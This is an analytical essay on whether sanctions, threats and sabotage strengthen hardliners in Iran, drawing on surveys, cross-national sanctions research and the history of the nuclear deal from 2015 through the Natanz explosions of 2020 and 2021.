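Psychologists call something a sacred value if people refuse to trade it for material benefits, however large. Dehghani and colleagues first looked for such attitudes to the nuclear programme in an online survey of 75 Iranians, nearly all with degrees. They classed respondents as holding a sacred value if they said that Iran shouldn't stop the programme "no matter how great the benefits are". Eight people, or 11 per cent, gave that answer.

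All 75 then judged an imaginary deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically cut military aid to Israel. In the version half of them read, the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. The payment made no difference to how much anger 67 of them predicted from the Iranian public. Among the other eight, those who read about the payment predicted much more anger than those who didn't, but eight people are far too few to support much of a conclusion.

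Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, with 1,997 Iranians recruited online. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. The programme was a sacred value for 14 per cent of the energy group (193 people) and 13 per cent of the weapons group (75 people). In the basic version of the deal they tested, Iran and Israel both gave up their programmes. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added a threat of further United Nations sanctions if Iran refused.

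In the energy experiment, people with a sacred value approved less of the deal and predicted more public anger when it came with either the money or the threat. The researchers pooled these two conditions because responses to them did not differ significantly. The result for anger is fairly solid (p = .013). The evidence for lower approval is weaker, with p = .041 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction, or about .08 on the usual two-sided test. Neither the money nor the threat affected the responses of other participants.

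The inequality v + p·c ≥ s from the two-level game does not describe these respondents, because raising the expected harm made the deal less attractive to them. The researchers found no such backlash over weapons and concluded that it was specific to energy. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the weapons experiment had only 75 people in the relevant group and could easily have missed an effect, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two experiments.

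The 14 per cent figure isn't a national estimate, since 83 per cent of the respondents were men, about three-quarters or more had degrees and over 40 per cent lived abroad. Among respondents living in Iran, 15 per cent held sacred values, compared with 10 per cent of those abroad. People who held them tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. Their political influence depends on how powerful their factions are. If they are concentrated in the IRGC or the supreme leader's office, a tenth of the public could be enough to block a deal that most Iranians would accept.

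### Economic pain and the protests of January 2026

Sanctions can lead people to blame foreigners for their poverty, but in the Maryland series this effect was limited. In 2015, 26 per cent said sanctions had hurt the economy more than mismanagement and corruption at home. The figure was 38 per cent in May 2019, a year after Trump's withdrawal, and still 38 per cent in October 2025, after the June war, when 61 per cent blamed their own officials.

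Merchants in Iran's bazaars began protesting at the end of December 2025, six months after the strikes and less than three months after the Maryland survey found signs of a rally. The protests spread across the country, and the authorities killed thousands of demonstrators. A quarter of GAMAAN's respondents said they had taken part. Of those, 71 per cent cited dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic, 62 per cent prices, inflation and corruption, and 55 per cent a call to protest by Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. Only 10 per cent cited Trump's declared support. Any goodwill the government gained from the June war did not prevent the protests. The two surveys don't prove that the same people changed their minds, however, because some of those who rallied may never have joined the protests.

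Anger at the government can also fade. GAMAAN's measure of support for regime change fell from 60 per cent in December 2022, during an earlier wave of protests, to 40 per cent by February 2024.

Reuters' *Iran's rulers survived the war* (2026) reports that the January protests affected the argument inside the regime. Four serving officials acknowledged or hinted that unrest could return if living standards did not improve, and a reformist former official said this risk was one reason Tehran accepted the June deal. A reformist has an interest in that account, but it is consistent with Pezeshkian's reported use of the blockade to win over the supreme leader. Hardliners instead came away from January confident that force could crush any dissent.

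The deal won little public support. In GAMAAN's survey, 68 per cent said that it did not serve the interests of the Iranian people, including 81 per cent of those who wanted regime change and 62 per cent of the regime's ideological loyalists. Maleki suspects that those who wanted regime change thought the deal would stabilise the regime, while loyalists saw it as a compromise with the country that had killed their leader. Reformists viewed it most favourably, but they made up only a tenth of the sample, and 48 per cent of them also rejected it.

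## Cross-national statistics on sanctions, repression and leaders

A government can ignore public opinion for years, so polls alone don't show whether foreign pressure changes who holds power or how they rule. Political scientists have studied this by comparing many countries, using tables with one row for each country in each year, such as Iraq in 1993. Each row records whether the country was under sanctions, along with its wealth, population, form of government and any civil war. The researchers then estimate how much more often an outcome, such as a coup, occurs after sanctions than in similar countries without them.

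Nobody has counted the hardliners in every government, so researchers rely on indirect signs of how hardliners fared, mainly the fall of leaders, state violence and the loss of civil liberties. Most of the studies cover economic sanctions rather than threats of attack.

### Do sanctions bring down leaders?

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, argues that coercion works only if it endangers the leader's position, since a leader who will stay in office either way has little reason to concede. Using data on 136 countries from 1947 to 1999, he found that sanctions raised a leader's yearly risk of losing power by about 28 per cent on average, for example from 10 in 100 to about 13 in 100.

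That estimate may be too high, because governments tend to sanction leaders who are already in trouble. Suppose 13 of 100 sanctioned leaders fall, but 12 would have fallen anyway. Sanctions removed only one leader, but a comparison with 100 secure leaders, of whom 10 fall, would suggest they removed three. In *Hazards or Hassles*, Licht (2015) allowed for such differences in risk and used better data on how leaders lost office. She found a much smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

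The average also combines very different governments. *Dealing with tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) studied authoritarian governments from 1960 to 1997. It found that sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through personal loyalty rather than a strong party or army, more likely to lose power, including through coups. Sanctions had little effect on leaders in single-party and military regimes. If that pattern still holds, sanctions would be unlikely to remove a Chinese leader. Iran is harder to classify because clerics, elected politicians and the IRGC share power.

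Even when a leader falls, these studies don't show whether a moderate replaces him. Officers who carry out a coup under foreign pressure may oppose concessions more strongly than he did.

### Repression and democracy

Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, argues that sanctions leave a leader with less money for his supporters and may encourage the opposition, so the leader uses more force to keep his allies in line and suppress protest. Wood tested this on 157 countries from 1976 to 2001, using a five-point scale of political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The table gives his estimates, for the period after the Cold War, of the chance that an undemocratic country at level 4 and not in civil war moves to level 5, the worst, within a year.

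| Severity of sanctions | US sanctions | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Mild, such as aid cuts (US) or arms embargoes (UN) | 7% | 9% |
| Moderate, such as partial trade bans | 10% | 16% |
| Comprehensive embargo | 14% | 25% |

Improvement also became less likely. Without sanctions, such a country had a 53 per cent chance of moving down one level in the following year. Under a comprehensive embargo, the chance was 35 per cent if the United States imposed it and 24 per cent if the United Nations did.

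The figures for UN sanctions are less certain than they look. Wood assumed that each step in severity has an equal effect on the underlying risk, but when he estimated each step separately, arms embargoes had no clear effect. His examples of severe UN sanctions are Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq, and war or rebellion affected all three. When he used another measure of repression, the gap between UN and US sanctions almost disappeared. He also acknowledges that governments often sanction countries already sliding into instability and repression, and that he could not fully separate that slide from the effect of the sanctions.

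Peksen (2009), in *Better or worse?*, found that sanctions between 1981 and 2000 worsened human rights abuses, even when they were meant to reduce them. Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, found that sanctions between 1972 and 2000 reduced democratic freedoms immediately and over the longer term, and that comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones. They argue that a regime can use economic hardship to weaken its opponents and cite the foreign threat to justify restricting political liberties.

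In the Weatherhead Center's *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman questioned this conclusion, partly because economic stress often precedes a move to democracy. In their data for 1990 to 2010, authoritarian countries tended to become more democratic under sanctions that explicitly demanded democracy, but not under sanctions in general. In data that run to 2021, however, countries under sanctions meant to promote democracy or human rights became less democratic than similar countries without them, even though Western governments had by then largely replaced broad embargoes with narrower measures, such as asset freezes and travel bans on officials. The results for human rights were mixed.

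Few of these results concern threats alone. Wood cites Li and Drury, who found that American threats of sanctions after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 did not improve human rights in China and may have made them worse.

More repression often gives the security services more money and authority. It also makes arguing for concessions riskier, but the repression scales don't record whether prisoners had argued for them.

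Some governments also use sanctions to justify their rule. In a 2014 article, Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest compared 120 episodes of sanctions against authoritarian governments between 1990 and 2011, looking for combinations of conditions that tended to produce the same outcome. Sanctions strengthened regimes that already had a strong claim to legitimacy and few economic or social ties to the countries imposing them. The ruler of such a regime can present hardship as necessary for independence, and few of his citizens have contacts abroad who might dispute this. Iran's regime fits this description because it bases its legitimacy on the revolution and the country has almost no trade with the United States.

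### How insiders profit from scarcity

Sanctions can also change which factions have money. When imports become scarce, their price at home rises above the price abroad, and anyone who can still bring them in keeps the difference. Those best placed to do so are the people who control borders, ports and permits, many of them security officials.

Iran's exchange rate shows how large the profit can be. In April 2018, shortly before the United States renewed its sanctions, the government fixed the official price of a dollar at 42,000 rials. By that autumn the street price had passed 150,000. An importer with a permit to buy $1 million at the official rate paid 42 billion rials. If he sold the goods at prices based on a street rate of 150,000, he received 150 billion. His profit of 108 billion rials was worth $720,000 at the street rate, before his other expenses. He could also undercut an honest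 competitor who had no permit.

Foreign firms also create an opening when they leave. In 2010 Shell and the Spanish company Repsol gave up a planned project at South Pars, Iran's largest gas field. Iranian contractors took it over, reportedly including Khatam al-Anbiya, the IRGC's construction and engineering company.

Private firms have fewer ways to cope. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (Rodriguez 2023) reviewed research on countries under sanctions and found that damage to government services spilled over into private business. Mohammad Reza Farzanegan and Nader Habibi (2025) estimated the effect on Iran's middle class by comparing Iran with a composite of other countries that had developed much like it before the severe sanctions of 2012. Between 2012 and 2019, the middle class's share of the population averaged about 17 percentage points lower in Iran than in the composite.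 The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set Iran apart after 2012, such as its government's own mistakes, so the true effect of sanctions could be smaller.

Narges Bajoghli, Vali Nasr and colleagues argue in *How Sanctions Work* (2024) that sanctions have strengthened the Iranian state, impoverished the population and made the government more repressive and militarised. If they are right, the sanctions have weakened the people most likely to support moderate politicians and enriched those politicians' opponents.

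The IRGC's economic power has other causes too. Khatam al-Anbiya grew out of the rebuilding after the 1980s war with Iraq. In 2009 a consortium with ties to the IRGC bought a controlling stake in the state telephone company, which Iran's government had chosen to privatise. Both happened before the heaviest sanctions.

Sanctions also hurt the IRGC's businesses. Khatam al-Anbiya withdrew from two other phases of South Pars in July 2010, weeks after the UN Security Council had named it in new sanctions. But the IRGC could lose income and still gain influence relative to private firms. For example, if state contracts were worth 100 in total, the IRGC's companies might hold 20 of them. If sanctions cut the total to 70 and the companies' share rose to 25 per cent, their contracts would fall to 17.5, while private firms' contracts would fall from 80 to 52.5. An IRGC commander could therefore want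 sanctions relief even while sanctions strengthened his faction.

In 1992 the UN imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, because of its role in the war in Bosnia. In a 2005 article Peter Andreas described how Slobodan Milošević's government relied on smugglers to bring in fuel and other goods. The smuggling kept the state running and enriched people close to the leadership, and the networks outlasted the embargo. Wood, who cites Andreas, notes that income from smuggling can keep a ruler's supporters loyal but reaches so few people that public protest remains likely.

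But the smuggling profits did not prevent a settlement. Milošević broke with the Bosnian Serb leaders in 1994 and signed the Dayton peace agreement in 1995, partly to end the sanctions. The insiders who profited from the embargo were either too weak to stop him or expected to do well without it.

Some rulers make the damage to private business worse. Oechslin (2013) notes that personalist rulers tend to respond to foreign pressure by cutting spending that supports production. When Zimbabwe faced a threat of sanctions in February 2002, President Robert Mugabe promised to speed up and extend the economic policies that were already ruining the country. By contrast, Escribà-Folch (2012) found that single-party regimes under sanctions spent more on subsidies and welfare payments, while military regimes spent more on goods and services, a category that includes soldiers' pay and equipment. Officers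 protected in this way have little reason to press for a deal.

### Countries that never started a weapons programme

All of these studies leave out governments that gave up a plan because they feared sanctions. Nicholas Miller's 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applies this point to nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions believable. Miller argues that governments that depended on American trade or protection then decided against starting weapons programmes. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

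In an invented example, 20 governments would start a programme if there were no threat of sanctions. Sixteen of them depend heavily on the United States, and the threat deters 14 of those. The other six of the 20 go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up its programme. The policy has prevented or ended 15 of the 20 programmes, or 75 per cent, but counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in six, or 17 per cent.

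The six visible governments would also probably contain many hardliners, since they went ahead partly because they were willing to do without American trade. North Korea had been under an American trade embargo since 1950, and the United States banned almost all trade with Iran in 1995. Their behaviour after that is weak evidence of how a government with more to lose would respond to a threat. Hardliners may also have been in charge in both countries before the sanctions.

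The number of countries starting nuclear weapons programmes might have fallen even without the American laws that Miller credits, because most states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Cold War later ended. The governments most exposed to American pressure also included friends and allies, such as Taiwan and South Korea. Their restraint is consistent with Putnam's conjecture that pressure works better between friendly countries, but it is weaker evidence about how enemies respond.

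A government that has not started a programme is also easier to deter, because it has no laboratories, contractors or officers whose careers depend on one. Miller found that sanctions were ineffective at stopping programmes already under way. That may be because, as he argues, only stubborn governments remained, or because the sanctions discredited officials who would have accepted limits. Country-year data could not distinguish these explanations, because both would appear as sanctions followed by no concession.

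North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, and Iran signed the JCPOA in 2015 and a memorandum with the United States in 2026. Officials who favoured limits must therefore have had some influence at those times. To find out how pressure affected these officials, researchers have to follow the same government over several years and see who gained or lost influence as the pressure eased and returned.

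## Iran from the 2015 nuclear deal to the 2021 election

Iran from 2015 to 2021 allows a comparison of hardliners' strength under different levels of foreign pressure. Ali Khamenei was supreme leader throughout, and Hassan Rouhani was president until August 2021. Foreign pressure eased, returned and then increased, while the hardliners went from losing the argument over the nuclear deal to controlling parliament and the presidency.

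### Who had to approve a deal

The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say on nuclear policy and commanded the armed forces, including the IRGC. The elected president ran the ministries and chaired the Supreme National Security Council, which included senior ministers, commanders, the heads of parliament and the judiciary, and the leader's representatives. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, the council usually worked by consensus, so that the system's most important people supported its major decisions. Parliament passed laws, but the Guardian Council, a panel of 12 clerics and lawyers, could veto them and also decided who could run for office. Khamenei chose six of the panel's members himself.

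Hurst (2016) argues in *The Iranian Nuclear Negotiations as a Two-Level Game* that Khamenei seldom dictated policy. He tried to get what he wanted without alienating any powerful faction, and he changed his position when opposition grew too strong.

In October 2009, Iran's negotiators agreed at Geneva to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad hoped that the deal would restore his standing after a disputed election. Western governments told their publics that it would significantly weaken Iran's nuclear capability, and these claims put Ahmadinejad under heavy pressure in Tehran. Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had favoured compromise, called the terms illegal. Khamenei withdrew his support, partly because Western praise made him suspect a trick.

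In May 2010 Iran accepted almost the same terms in a deal with Brazil and Turkey. Hurst concludes that the terms had not been the problem in 2009. By 2010, though, the government had also crushed the protests over the election, and Ahmadinejad's critics had less to gain by attacking him. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the absence of boasts by Western governments.

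Khamenei backed the JCPOA in 2015 although it contained limits he had long opposed. Hurst thinks sanctions contributed to this decision but would not have been enough if Washington had still refused to let Iran enrich uranium. He also thinks Khamenei wanted to recover the legitimacy the regime had lost in 2009 and to depend less on the IRGC, which had gained influence by suppressing that year's protests. Hurst infers these motives from Khamenei's situation, so they are less certain than the US concession on enrichment.

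According to the news site IranWire, hardline members of parliament fought the agreement for two months, believing that Khamenei opposed it. A first vote on 11 October passed by only 139 to 100, but two days later parliament approved the full bill by 161 to 59. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, writes that Khamenei had sent a message asking for quick approval, and that members complied in less than 20 minutes, some without reading the text.

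Parliament attached conditions when it approved the deal. The approval law, which appears in the Belfer Center's *Translation of Iranian legislation approving nuclear deal*, made actions based on "pressure or threat" grounds for reconsidering Iran's cooperation. If sanctions returned, the government had to stop its voluntary cooperation and raise its enrichment capacity to a fixed target within two years. Iranian legislators had therefore planned a response to a broken agreement almost three years before Trump withdrew from it.

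### What Rouhani and Zarif staked on the deal

Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 on a promise to end sanctions and improve the economy. He had far more to lose from a failed agreement than Khamenei, who could say that he had doubted the Americans all along. Khalaji argues that Khamenei often says something different in public from what he wants, so that others take the blame if a policy fails.

Rouhani's government also cited its weakness at home when negotiating abroad. Reuters' *Iran tells West President Rouhani at risk if talks fail* (February 2015) cited three senior Iranian officials who said that Foreign Minister Javad Zarif had told US Secretary of State John Kerry that failure of the nuclear talks would probably finish Rouhani politically. Zarif denied raising domestic issues, and a senior American official called the story untrue. Other Western officials said that the Iranian delegation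 had made the argument. They suspected it was a bargaining tactic, but agreed that failure would badly damage Rouhani.

The warning may have been both sincere and useful. It probably wasn't decisive, since Hurst attributes President Barack Obama's main concession, on enrichment, mostly to his fear that the alternative was war.

### The American exit and Iran's response

The JCPOA limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 202 kilograms. At its main enrichment plant, Natanz, Iran could run only 5,060 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), all of the oldest type. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement does.

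On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal. He objected that its limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its armed allies. Sanctions on some kinds of business with Iran returned in August, after companies had been given 90 days to end it. Sanctions on buying Iran's oil or dealing with its central bank returned in November, after a 180-day deadline. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out 12 demands, including an end to all uranium enrichment, and the administration called its policy "maximum pressure".

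Iran stayed within the limits for another year, as IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed. Its government later claimed, in a note to the IAEA published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), that it had shown "strategic patience" because the other parties to the deal asked for time to make up for the American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany set up a trading channel for this purpose, but it completed only one transaction.

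In the spring of 2019 Washington stopped exempting the remaining buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions. On 8 May, a year after the United States left the deal, Rouhani announced that Iran would reduce its compliance in steps, about 60 days apart, unless it received relief. In July Iran exceeded the deal's stockpile limit and raised enrichment to about 4.5 per cent. It lifted limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site, in November.

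Iran took the fifth step on 5 January 2020, when it said that it would no longer observe any operational limits. The announcement was already due that week under the 60-day schedule, though it looked like retaliation for the American strike that had killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of the IRGC's foreign-operations arm, two days earlier.

Iran had claimed the freedom to exceed the deal's limits but used little of it. In November 2020 its stockpile of enriched uranium was 12 times the limit, but quarterly production had fallen from 533 to 338 kilograms, and enrichment remained at 4.5 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* concluded that Tehran was avoiding steps that would make it hard to return to the agreement. Rouhani's cautious policy therefore survived two years of sanctions and the killing of Soleimani.

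### Moderates lose the argument and then parliament

Rouhani's political position was much weaker. After the American exit, Khamenei reminded officials that he had warned them against trusting Washington, and in August 2018 he said that allowing the talks had been a mistake. In February 2019 Zarif, under pressure from hardliners, announced his resignation on social media. Rouhani rejected it as "against the country's interests", according to DW's *Iran's Rouhani backs foreign minister* (2019).

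In the parliamentary election of 21 February 2020, conservatives and hardliners won roughly three-quarters of the seats. The Guardian Council had barred thousands of candidates, including about 90 sitting members. Turnout fell from about 62 per cent in 2016 to about 43 per cent, the lowest for a parliamentary election since the 1979 revolution.

The disqualifications explain much of this result, but the council had also barred most reformists in 2016, just after sanctions were lifted. Rouhani's allies still won all 30 of Tehran's seats that year, while hardliners won all 30 in 2020. The council was harsher in 2020 and removed more incumbents, but many people who had voted for moderates in 2016 also stayed home.

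They had reasons besides the failed agreement. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices, and security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. In January 2020 the IRGC shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran denied responsibility for three days. The authorities also announced the country's first coronavirus cases two days before the vote.

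Soleimani's death had brought huge crowds onto the streets only seven weeks before the election. If it also rallied people behind the government, that support didn't bring them to the polls. His death may have helped hardliners by motivating their most loyal supporters, who matter more when turnout is low, but the national results can't show whether it did.

### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

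Joe Biden won the American presidency in November 2020 after promising to rejoin the agreement if Iran complied with it again. On 27 November attackers near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the nuclear weapons project that, by the IAEA's assessment, Iran ended in 2003. Iran blamed Israel. Israel did not comment, but unnamed American officials told *The New York Times* that it was responsible.

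Rouhani warned the next day against taking "the bait" by overreacting. On 29 November, 232 of the 246 members of parliament present voted to put a bill on the nuclear programme on its fastest track (Financial Tribune, *Parliament Passes Motion for Removal of Sanctions*). Members also issued a statement calling for restrictions on inspections in retaliation for the killing. In the vote on the draft bill itself, 251 of 260 members were in favour (Iran International, *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff*).

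The bill was already well advanced before the killing. On 2 November, 25 days earlier, parliament voted to treat it as urgent, and its national security committee then began reviewing the articles. Some news reports wrongly described that vote as final approval.

The table compares the early version of the law with the final one. The early terms come from Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Propose ‘Strategic’ Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) and World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*, and the final terms come from the translation in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

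| Requirement | Bill in early November | Law in December |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich to 20 per cent, at least 120 kg a year | Start within two months | Start immediately |
| Total output of enriched uranium | At least 500 kg a month | At least 500 kg a month |
| Second-generation centrifuges (IR-2m) | 1,000 within three months | 1,000 within three months |
| Sixth-generation centrifuges (IR-6) | 164, then 1,000 by March 2021 | 164 within three months, 1,000 within a year |
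| Uranium metal plant at Isfahan | Within five months | Within five months |
| Stop applying the Additional Protocol if oil sales and banking are not back to normal | After three months | After two months |

The main demands were all in the earlier text, so the killing did not create them. It probably did bring the vote forward and shorten two important deadlines. Parliament wanted to give foreign governments only one month before cutting inspections, and the Guardian Council extended this to two. But lawmakers allowed more time for the most advanced centrifuges.

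The step to 20 per cent was serious because most of the enrichment needed for a weapon is done by that point. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are of the type that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching to 20 per cent means removing about 965 of the others, and reaching the 90 per cent used in weapons means removing only about 27 more. The Arms Control Association estimated that 120 kilograms at 20 per cent was about half of what Iran would need to enrich further for one bomb.

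Rouhani said the bill would harm diplomacy, and his foreign ministry called it neither necessary nor useful. The government also argued that nuclear policy was outside parliament's authority. But officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties, and Zarif promised on 3 December to implement it.

### Whether Khamenei wanted the law

Khalaji thought at the time that the law was partly for show. Khamenei could have ignored it, and he seemed reluctant to take irreversible steps that might spoil an offer from Biden. But Iran did implement the law. In January 2021 it began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, producing about 10 kilograms a month. On 23 February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, though it agreed with the IAEA to keep some monitoring for a time. That agreement angered members of parliament.

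Khamenei appears to have favoured the law or soon come to favour it. Ali Shamkhani, the Supreme National Security Council's secretary and Khamenei's representative on it, openly sided with parliament. According to Iran International's *Iran Security Council Spokesman Highlights Divisions Over Nuclear Talks*, the government's spokesman, Ali Rabiee, suggested in a complaint that the council's secretariat had lobbied for the bill without telling the president. Zarif later said that Khamenei had told him and Rouhani that the law "must be carried out". Khamenei publicly called it a good law in February 2021, and in July 2024 he was still defending it as "very much the right thing to do".

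If Khamenei wanted the law anyway, the killing mainly affected its timing. He may instead have accepted it because siding with Rouhani after the killing would have looked weak. His later praise for the law fits both explanations, since a leader would be unlikely to admit that he had given way to parliament. The council secretariat's lobbying is better evidence that he wanted the law, although a subordinate may act on his own.

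Parliament would probably have passed a similar bill without the killing, because it already had a draft and enough votes. But Khamenei might have kept the bill in committee until Biden took office on 20 January. Even a two-month delay could have given American and Iranian negotiators a quieter start. Instead, the deadline on inspections came less than five weeks after the inauguration.

### The Vienna talks and the 2021 election

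Iran and the other parties to the JCPOA held six rounds of talks in Vienna between April and June 2021, with the Americans taking part indirectly. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, led Iran's team.

The law expanded the programme that any agreement from the talks would have to reverse. It also set a high standard for relief, because it referred to lifting all sanctions, including those over Iran's military and its human rights record. The JCPOA had mainly concerned nuclear sanctions. The law also required the government to report to parliament, whose committees would assess whether the other side had complied.

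In July, Rabiee said the government had negotiated a draft that would lift most sanctions, but that a committee of the Supreme National Security Council had found it incompatible with the law. Axios' *Iran's Security Council rejects draft nuclear deal with U.S., spokesman says* (2021) reports that the committee consisted of hardliners and members of the next government. The council's spokesman replied that there had been no agreement to reject and blamed American "bullying". The State Department also denied that the parties had reached a final agreement.

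Rouhani, who had every reason to blame parliament, claimed that the sanctions would have ended in March without the law. This is doubtful because Khamenei had set much the same condition himself. On 7 February he said that Iran would return to its commitments only after the United States had lifted all sanctions and Iran had verified this. He called this Iran's "irrevocable and definitive policy". In 2015 Khamenei had got a reluctant parliament to approve the JCPOA within minutes, and if he had wanted the Vienna draft, he could probably have got parliament to approve that too.

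The law may still have made it easier for him to refuse, since negotiators could point to legal limits, but it also made Rouhani look powerless. An Iranian commentator quoted in NIAC's *Iran Moves Forward with Nuclear Expansion* worried that Biden might decide Rouhani wasn't worth negotiating with.

Iranians elected Rouhani's successor on 18 June. The Guardian Council approved only seven of about 590 candidates. It excluded Ali Larijani, who had been speaker when parliament approved the JCPOA, and Eshaq Jahangiri, Rouhani's first vice president. Ebrahim Raisi, the hardline head of the judiciary, won with about 62 per cent of the vote. Turnout was about 49 per cent, compared with 73 per cent in 2017, when Raisi had lost to Rouhani.

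Raisi received about 18 million votes, only around 2 million more than when he lost in 2017. Rouhani had won that election with 23.5 million votes, while the leading moderate in 2021 received about 2.4 million. The hardliners therefore gained the presidency mainly because their opponents were excluded or stayed away, and the result is little evidence of whether threats had converted moderate voters. The exclusions did not require a foreign threat either, since the Guardian Council had been barring reformists for decades.

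US policy did deprive moderates of an argument for getting their supporters to vote. Biden kept Trump's sanctions in force while his officials negotiated, and Rouhani had no sanctions relief to show voters before the election.

Diplomacy continued under hardline control. Raisi's government returned to the Vienna talks in November 2021, and they came close to an agreement before pausing in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. By September they were deadlocked. Disputes that year included Iran's demand that Washington stop classing the IRGC as a terrorist organisation, and an IAEA investigation of old uranium traces. The 2020 law did not cause these disputes, but the expanded nuclear programme made it harder to agree on each side's concessions.

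### A broken promise and a threat

When the United States left the deal, it broke a promise and began a campaign of threats, and either could have helped hardliners. The inequality v + p·c ≥ s helps separate the two. A broken promise lowers v, the value of a deal, because officials no longer expect to receive its benefits. A threat adds the expected harm p·c and may raise s, the loss from yielding.

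Suppose a deal requires Iran to give up something worth 4 and brings relief worth 10 if Washington keeps its word. Officials who see an 80 per cent chance of that would value the deal at 4. After a broken promise, they might put the chance at 30 per cent, which would lower the deal's value to −1. They would then refuse it even without a foreign threat or any risk of being called weak at home. A threat with an expected harm of 2 would make the deal acceptable again, as long as the harm from yielding was no more than 1.

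People who refuse a deal because of a broken promise would probably ask for guarantees or for benefits in advance, while people who refuse because of a threat would probably object to giving in even with guarantees. Iranian demands after 2018 mostly fit the first pattern. Tehran offered to reverse its breaches if sanctions ended, and in July 2021 Khamenei complained that the Americans would not promise to stay in the agreement. He also objected to an American clause on future talks about missiles and regional issues, which he saw as a pretext for interference. That objection is closer to the second pattern. Demands for guarantees can also be an excuse, since a leader who doesn't want a deal can ask for a promise that no American president can make.

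The timing also suggests that the broken promise mattered more than the threats. Iran kept complying after Washington reimposed sanctions and issued its 12 demands, while European governments still offered hope of trade. It began breaching the deal when that hope had nearly gone. However, Iran may also have been waiting for a new American president, and the sanctions hurt more as time passed.

The killing of Fakhrizadeh is poor evidence about threats of either kind, because it came with no demand that Iran could have met. The Arms Control Association suggested that the attackers might have wanted to provoke a rash Iranian reaction and so obstruct Biden's diplomacy. If so, they would have counted a stronger hardline camp in Tehran as a success.

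## Sabotage and attacks on Iran, 2010 to 2026

The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 was one of many attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which has probably been sabotaged for longer than any other strategic programme. The early attacks were mostly secret and aimed at machines, while those of 2025 and 2026 were open and killed generals, scientists and the supreme leader.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. At Natanz it changed the speed of centrifuges until some broke, and it hid the changes from the engineers. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. *The New York Times* later reported that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has admitted this.

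The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Officials in the Obama administration said it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the harm was much smaller, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Her figures make a two-year delay hard to believe, although output might have risen faster without the worm.

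Iran expanded its nuclear programme in the same period. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010, and in June 2011 it announced that it would triple that output and move it to Fordow, a site under a mountain. Stuxnet may have contributed to the second decision but doesn't explain the first, since Tehran probably hadn't yet found the worm and the fuel-swap deal had just collapsed.

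Nobody claimed responsibility for the worm or attached a demand to it, so no Iranian official had to argue for giving in. It had no visible effect on the balance between factions, and three years later Iranians elected Rouhani. Attacks on people were harder to hide. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four men linked to the programme. A fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010, and within three months President Ahmadinejad put him in charge of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

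### Two explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Outside estimates put the resulting delay at one or two years. Iran did not raise its enrichment level in response. In September it said it would build a new hall "in the heart of the mountains" near the site, and satellite images later showed tunnels under a neighbouring peak, Pickaxe Mountain. Israel National News reported that Trump threatened the mountain in November 2026.

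The next explosion came on 11 April 2021, five days after the Vienna talks opened. It cut the power to the underground enrichment halls and damaged the centrifuges inside. Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that recovery would take at least nine months. IAEA figures show a real loss. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew by about 273 kilograms that quarter, compared with about 525 kilograms the quarter before.

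Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet. Going from 20 to 60 per cent removes about 23 of every 27 unwanted atoms that must be removed to get from 20 per cent to weapons grade. Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage. Because he was a moderate and talks were under way, this is the clearest case of an attack that led to escalation.

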